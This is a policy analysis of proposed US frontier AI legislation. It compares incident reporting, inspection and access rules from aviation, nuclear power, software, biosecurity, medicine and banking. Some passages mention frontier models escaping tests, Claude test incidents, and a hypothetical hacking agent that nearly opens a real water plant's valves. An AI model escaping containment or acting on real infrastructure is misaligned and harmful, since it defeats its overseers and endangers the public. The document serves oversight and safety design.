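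Hiring is also a problem, because the people best able to test frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that make them, and many will want to go back. Khan recommends rules that keep staff out of decisions about former employers and make them wait before returning to industry. But too long a wait will put off good applicants, particularly since the companies pay more.

The regulator also has to know what the law means. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents it covered. "Loss of control" and "severe risk" could take as long to define. Legislators could avoid some of this delay by putting provisional definitions in the statute, with examples, and letting the agency improve them later.

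### Federal and state authority

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June House draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It would have overridden a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

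The July FRONTIER text was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but it preserved general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI. The sponsors' summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive, and courts might have taken years to settle the matter. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. The Senate negotiators' September draft did override them, so it is still undecided whether federal law will do so.

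Many AI companies and Trump administration officials favour preemption. Representative Scott Peters supported FRONTIER as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The best argument for preemption is that a developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people in the other 49, who had no vote on it. States could also make incompatible demands. For example, one might require a company to publish a test result that another requires it to keep secret.

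Preemption has opponents in both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors similarly describe their bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

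The patchwork of laws is a modest burden so far, because the three state laws are very similar and a company that sells in Europe has to meet the EU's rules anyway. The patchwork would be a much stronger objection if 20 states required 20 different audits. Congress could prevent that by standardizing forms, deadlines and definitions while leaving states free to add protections that don't conflict with federal ones.

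Khan warns that federal preemption of state law can take effect at once, while tests, definitions and auditors may take years to put in place. If Congress displaced California's reporting duty in January 2027 and the federal one began in July 2028, a developer that lost control of a model during those 18 months might not have to tell any American regulator. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty had taken effect and the agency had the staff to apply it.

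States can also help enforce a federal law. The July FRONTIER text would let state attorneys general who opted in sue for the same fines the federal government could seek. If Commerce had too few lawyers or an administration wanted to protect a favoured company, California could still bring a case. Its officials would already have experience applying the state's own law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the choices they make now to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

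## Existing structures that could be adapted

Other industries have dealt with many of these problems for decades, so legislators can copy parts of an AI law from them. For example, pilots already report their own mistakes, and the government controls who can handle anthrax. But each system depends on facts about its industry, some of which aren't true of AI.

### Confidential reports in aviation

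On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

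The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted pilots to report such mistakes but realized they would not trust an agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, as described in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since April 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers describe what went wrong, and two analysts read each report within five working days. Staff then remove anything that could identify the person and destroy the original. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine people who report or suspend their licences if they broke a rule inadvertently, committed no crime, caused no accident, had no other violation in the past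 five years and reported within ten days.

By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to simple fixes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather.

A similar system would suit AI near misses, which most of the reporting rules don't cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive incident reports and also be able to fine the companies that sent them, a combination the FAA avoided. It would be better for individual engineers to send reports to a research body with no power to punish, such as a national laboratory. The law would also have to stop companies from retaliating, because an engineer at an AI company has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator.

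Removing names will not do much to hide which company filed a report in an industry with so few companies. A report about a confusing taxiway could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but perhaps five companies could have had a frontier model escape from a particular kind of test, and the details would probably identify the one that did. The organization playing NASA's role for AI could combine similar reports or describe only the hazard, but other developers would then have less information to act on.

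### Investigators who don't regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States. Congress moved it out of the Transportation Department in 1974 because the department might be partly at fault in an accident. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed.

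The NTSB's independence mattered after an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had previously come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times over about three years. According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA could have searched at any time. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after a near miss at the same spot in 2013. The FAA did neither. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, which an investigator employed by the FAA would have had trouble writing.

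The collision also shows that someone has to read the collected reports, look for patterns in them and be accountable for the response. The Transportation Secretary must respond to each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. An AI law could require developers and agencies to respond to recommendations in writing too, with a shorter deadline.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR is investigating the Claude incidents because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a board with legal powers could demand the logs without the company's consent. Volunteers have built public databases of AI incidents modeled on aviation's, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they cover many industries and have no investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls aviation's separation of operators, regulators and investigators essential, because without it companies tend to suppress incident reports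 or regulators tend to politicize them.

An AI board would need a rule on keeping evidence, as aviation has for flight recorders. Even with that rule, investigators had no cockpit audio after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. Anthropic normally keeps records of its approved Mythos users for 30 days. If one of those users had caused an incident that went unnoticed for seven months, as the first Claude incident did, investigators would have had almost no records to examine.

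The board also took a year to finish its work on the Washington collision, and by then an AI developer would have replaced the model under investigation. But it issued urgent recommendations 37 days after the crash. An AI board should also issue urgent recommendations before it has a full explanation, and should aim to do so within days.

### Graded deadlines and peer inspection at nuclear plants

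A near miss also preceded the worst accident at a US nuclear power plant. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. They realized their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did not. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake, and the reactor core was severely damaged, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident in 1979.

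The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees more than 90 power reactors and sets shorter reporting deadlines for more serious events. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its rules in May 2025. Under the rules at the time, a plant that declared an emergency had to alert state and local officials within 15 minutes and the NRC within an hour. Plants had four hours to report a shutdown required by their safety limits, and eight hours to report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the system had not been needed. They had to submit a written analysis within 60 days. Plants also rehearsed a full emergency every two years while federal officials graded them.

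The eight-hour category is the most useful part for AI because it covers near misses. A developer could have one hour to report a model running on servers the developer doesn't control, and eight hours to report that a barrier around a test had failed, even if the model never got through. But AI developers have no agreed list of barriers, whereas a reactor's licence describes its safety systems in detail. Each developer would first have to list its own barriers, such as network isolation, live monitoring and two-party approval, and a regulator would have to check that the list was complete.

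After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. These peers run the same kind of equipment every day, so they can notice problems that an official might miss. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and a good grade lowers a plant's insurance premiums.

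Peer inspection would be harder in AI. The utilities that founded the institute mostly served separate areas, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked, while an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a direct rival's secrets. Inspectors could still check how a developer isolates its tests and guards its weights without seeing how it trains models. They would also have to work for a body that doesn't lobby. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended in 2011 that the oil industry create a similar institute and warned against leaving safety to the industry's main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry then set up its safety centre inside that group.

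*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI because of the size of the possible disaster. It also draws a warning from research on Japanese regulation, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures before the Fukushima accident while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. An AI developer could likewise pass every test on a fixed list and avoid asking about anything else, so inspectors need to be free to ask questions that aren't on the list.

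### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

A researcher who privately reports a software flaw normally agrees with the software's maker on a publication date, and the maker prepares a fix in the meantime. If the maker doesn't respond, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. The threat of publication discourages companies from ignoring reports.

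The CVE Program, a catalogue that the US government funds, gives published flaws an identifier. It added about 40,000 flaws in 2024, while the federal cybersecurity agency CISA added fewer than 200 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. A hospital with three technicians can't repair everything in the CVE catalogue, but it can work through CISA's list.

The 2024 proposal for reporting dangerous AI capabilities borrowed this sequence, and AI would benefit from a short urgent list too. But the deadlines only make sense if the maker can repair the flaw, and an AI developer can't repair the systems its model might help someone attack, such as water pumps. The publication date should therefore depend on how long the targets need to protect themselves, which may be much longer than 90 days.

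The maker also decides who learns of a flaw before it is made public. Researchers told Intel in 2017 about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. Intel informed other technology companies, but it later told Congress that it had not informed US cybersecurity officials until the news became public in January 2018. An AI developer shouldn't have that choice when its model can attack public services, because the agencies that protect those services need to start work immediately.

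### One near miss in three systems

Suppose an AI agent is taking a hacking test, and its developer has told it that the water plant it is attacking is simulated. But a contractor set up the network wrongly, and the agent is connected to a real plant. An engineer notices the mistake and cuts the connection a second before the agent would have opened the valves, so nobody is harmed. What happens next depends on which industry's rules apply.

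Under aviation's rules, the engineer has ten days to send a confidential report, and analysts read it within about a week. If they think the hazard is serious, they warn other developers and the water authorities without naming anyone, perhaps 17 days after the event. She won't be fined for an honest mistake of her own. Her employer may never hear of the report, and officials may not know which company to inspect.

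Under the nuclear rules, the company must tell the regulator within eight hours that a barrier has failed, and the regulator normally posts a notice that names the company. The company must submit a full analysis within 60 days. A prompt report may reduce any penalty but gives the company no immunity, so a company that expects nobody to find out has a reason to keep quiet. The law protects engineers from retaliation if they report the problem themselves.

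Under software practice, the developer tells the contractor privately. Other developers that use the same contractor may not hear about the mistake for 90 days. They may never hear about it, because the catalogue of flaws mainly covers faults in products rather than mistakes in setting them up, like this one. An outside researcher who had found the mistake would be protected if the contractor had promised not to sue people who report flaws in good faith.

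| System | Who learns first | When others learn | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A neutral research agency | Days or weeks later, without names | The person who reports, against fines for honest mistakes |
| Nuclear power | The regulator, within eight hours | Soon afterwards, with the company's name | Employees, against retaliation; little for the company |
| Software | Whoever can repair the fault | After a repair, or typically 45 to 90 days | Researchers, if the company has promised it |

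The software approach would be the worst fit for this near miss, because secrecy would keep the warning from other developers who could be running tests on the same faulty network, and publishing it wouldn't help attackers much. A company report within eight hours and a confidential channel for engineers would work well together, because the channel would reveal cases that companies had left out of their reports. Secrecy would make more sense if the test had shown that the agent could open the valves of any plant that used a common controller.

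### A reporting law without settled definitions

The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires covered organizations to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to decide which organizations and incidents the law would cover. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for a final version, and sent one to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

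CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, explain that an incident would count if it caused, for example, a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, even in a system that had nothing to do with critical services. If a hacker copied a water utility's staff directory, the utility would have to decide within three days whether the loss was substantial. At public meetings in June, several companies and trade groups said that such wording would flood CISA with reports of little value. CISA kept asking them for better wording, which suggests that it is hard to find.

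A common vocabulary could prevent the same delay in an AI law, but researchers don't yet have one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organizations define, categorize and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes the incidents hard to compare. It proposes a standard template for reports.

Congress could also set a default that applies if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to write rules on burying hazardous waste, and provided that strict bans would take effect automatically if the agency was late. CIRCIA has no such provision, so no one has to report under it until the rule takes effect. An AI law could include a broad provisional definition that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline.

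Some of CIRCIA is still worth copying. Regulators can't base enforcement on the contents of a report, companies don't lose legal privileges by reporting, and the public can't obtain the reports through freedom of information requests. The Act also lets one report satisfy two agencies if their requirements are similar enough, but CISA identified no existing requirement in its proposal that would qualify. AI developers already have separate forms to complete for California and the EU, so an AI law should itself list which reports count as equivalent.

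### Dangerous pathogens and DNA orders

Since the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress has required anyone who holds any of about 60 dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register with the federal government. The FBI checks each person who will have access. Inspectors visit the laboratories, officials approve each transfer in advance, and laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately. The programme's recent annual reports list fewer than 250 registered institutions.

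These rules are a good model for protecting model weights, since even fewer organizations hold frontier weights. AI developers now vet their own staff, but the FBI can search intelligence records that no employer can see. The requirement to get transfers approved could apply whenever a developer copies its weights to another company's data centre.

Counting the stock can reveal a stolen vial but not a copied file, because the original stays in place. Regulators would have to check the limits on outgoing data instead. Vetting has also failed before. The Justice Department concluded that an Army scientist with authorized access to anthrax had sent the 2001 letters.

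Another failure resembles the one in the Claude tests. For about a decade, an Army laboratory in Utah sent out anthrax samples that its staff wrongly believed they had killed, and the samples reached more than 80 laboratories before anyone noticed in 2015. Anthropic also wrongly believed its test environments were offline. In both cases, someone other than the people who built the safeguard should have tested it.

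Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if they find a match, check who the customer is and why they want it. US guidelines long called for checking stretches of at least 200 units of DNA, and a 2023 revision lowered this minimum to 50, starting in October 2026. The guidance is voluntary. A 2024 federal framework made research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

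Screening has known gaps. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a Microsoft-led team, used AI tools to redesign known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and an update then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

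Screening DNA orders resembles filtering requests to an AI model and then checking the user's identity. A customer can try to evade screening by splitting an order between companies, just as a user can ask one developer's model for half of an attack program and a rival's model for the rest. To detect this, developers would need a way to compare suspicious requests without revealing their customers' work. Dangerous requests are also harder to recognize than dangerous DNA, because a request can be worded in far more ways than a DNA sequence can encode a known toxin.

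### Restricted medicines

Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, causes severe birth defects. It is also very effective, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts it instead of banning it. Doctors and pharmacies must enrol in a safety programme, and patients who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests to keep getting the drug. The FDA has listed some 60 to 70 safety programmes in recent years, though not all restrict who can get the medicine.

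The FDA's system of drug restrictions is probably the best model for tiered access to AI because it fits each restriction to one risk. The FDA can also relax a restriction as evidence comes in. In 2025 it ended a safety programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia medicine, after deciding that patients no longer needed the programme to stay safe. Access rules for AI should have review dates, since a hacking ability that is dangerous this year may be harmless once defenders have repaired their systems.

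In medicine, some drug manufacturers misused their role as gatekeepers by citing safety programmes when they refused to sell samples to rivals that wanted to make cheaper versions. In 2019 Congress gave those rivals the right to sue. An AI developer that denies access to a competitor's security team could face a similar claim.

Monitoring continues after a drug is approved. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA receives around two million reports of side effects and errors a year. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a further trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

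AI developers can copy the 15-day deadline more easily than they can obtain similar reports. They have to search for misuse themselves because a criminal who gets help from a model will not report it, whereas a patient who falls ill has good reason to tell a doctor.

### Banks' checks on their customers

Banks have long had to look for customers who hide what they are doing. A US bank must verify each new customer's identity and watch for unusual transactions. When it suspects a crime, it normally has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it from telling the customer about the report.

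FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 18,000 each working day. Investigators seem to use few of them. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4%. Banks have a reason to present the reports as little used, since they want less paperwork, but public bodies have found similar patterns. Europol reported in 2017 that about 10% of such reports in the EU led to further investigation. For a different kind of report, on large cash transactions, the Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement had accessed only about 5% of those filed over ten years.

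These figures understate the value of the reports. An old report can help when its subject turns up in a later case. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency say that more than 80% of their cases involve someone who appears in banks' filings. But a stored report is much less useful against someone who will attack a hospital next week. AI developers should therefore report only serious cases that a person has reviewed, and the recipient should tell them which reports helped. Otherwise, developers will file reports to protect themselves, as banks do.

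Banks can also warn one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without being sued for it. A similar protection would help AI developers, since a user whom OpenAI has banned for writing malware can open an account with Anthropic the same day. People would need a way to correct mistakes, however. The Treasury acknowledged in 2023 that banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, to avoid trouble. AI developers could likewise cut off toxicologists as a group.

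Banks can spot suspicious activity more easily than AI companies can because they know what normal behaviour looks like. If a teacher who earns $4,000 a month suddenly receives $300,000, the bank can ask why. If a teacher asks a chatbot about network security, it is harder to tell whether anything is wrong, because the teacher may just have a new hobby.

### Where AI differs

Scholars disagree about how much the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison say that AI has many uses, that private companies lead its development and that software is hard to monitor. Hatz replies that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of the research, but legislators still need to know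 which parts of each existing system to leave out.

Inventories and recalls do not work well for AI models because models are easy to copy. A country that gives away uranium has less of it, and a manufacturer can ask pharmacies to return a bad medicine. A developer that releases a model's weights still has them and cannot get the copies back. Hatz notes that such a release has no direct nuclear parallel. But copying makes incident reports more valuable, because every copy of a model has the same faults, so one hospital's report can warn all the others that use it.

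Slow approval processes don't work for technology that changes quickly. Khan notes that in June Anthropic proposed FAA-style testing, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The FAA can spend years certifying an aircraft design that will fly for decades, but AI developers release new versions within months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar point about clinical trials and aviation. It adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether a patient has recovered or an aircraft is fit to fly. The government could approve a developer's testing process every year or two after an in-depth review, and run shorter tests on each model.

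Lists of dangerous items and approved uses are hard to apply to general models because these models serve so many purposes. The FDA weighs a medicine's risks against its benefits for a particular disease. Nobody could do that for every use of a model that writes poems, repairs software and answers questions about viruses. Restricting specific abilities, such as writing exploits, avoids much of this problem.

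The small number of developers undermines anonymous reporting and peer inspection, but it makes direct inspection much easier. The NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear plant. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. Having so few developers also weakens shared insurance. After a large nuclear accident, every US reactor operator has to contribute, making about $16 billion available in total. Five AI developers would have to promise $3.2 billion each to match that, which Google could afford but a start-up could not.

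Without an accident history, AI regulators can't set safety targets based on statistics. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million similar tasks without a failure. At 10,000 tasks a day, that takes 300 days. If the developer replaces the model after 90 days, the testers must start again unless they can show that the new version behaves like the old one. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights by nearly identical aircraft, but for now AI regulators have to rely more on near misses and tests of individual barriers.

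### The best available model for each requirement

| Requirement | Best available model | Change needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks throughout a model's life | Monitoring of medicines after approval | Start with internal use, and search logs instead of waiting for complaints |
| Independent checks | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Let inspectors go beyond a fixed checklist; limit rivals' staff to containment and security |
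| Reporting incidents | Graded nuclear deadlines | Make developers list their barriers; have a broad definition apply if the agency is late |
| Reporting near misses | NASA's confidential aviation reports | Ban retaliation by employers, and remove details that identify a company |
| Warning of dangerous capabilities | Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Tell public defenders at once, and set the publication date by how long targets need |
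| Learning from serious incidents | Independent crash investigation | Require developers to keep logs, and issue first recommendations within days |
| Responding in an emergency | Graded exercises at nuclear plants | Rehearse shutting down models and working without them |
| Protecting weights | Select-agent rules | Check limits on outgoing data instead of counting stock |
| Deciding who may use a dangerous ability | Restricted medicines | Restrict abilities instead of whole models, and add appeals and review dates |
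| Restricting harmful requests | DNA screening, with banks' protection for sharing warnings | Compare suspicious requests across developers, and let users correct mistakes |
| Paying for large disasters | Shared nuclear insurance | Set contributions by size and risk, since there are few developers to share the cost |
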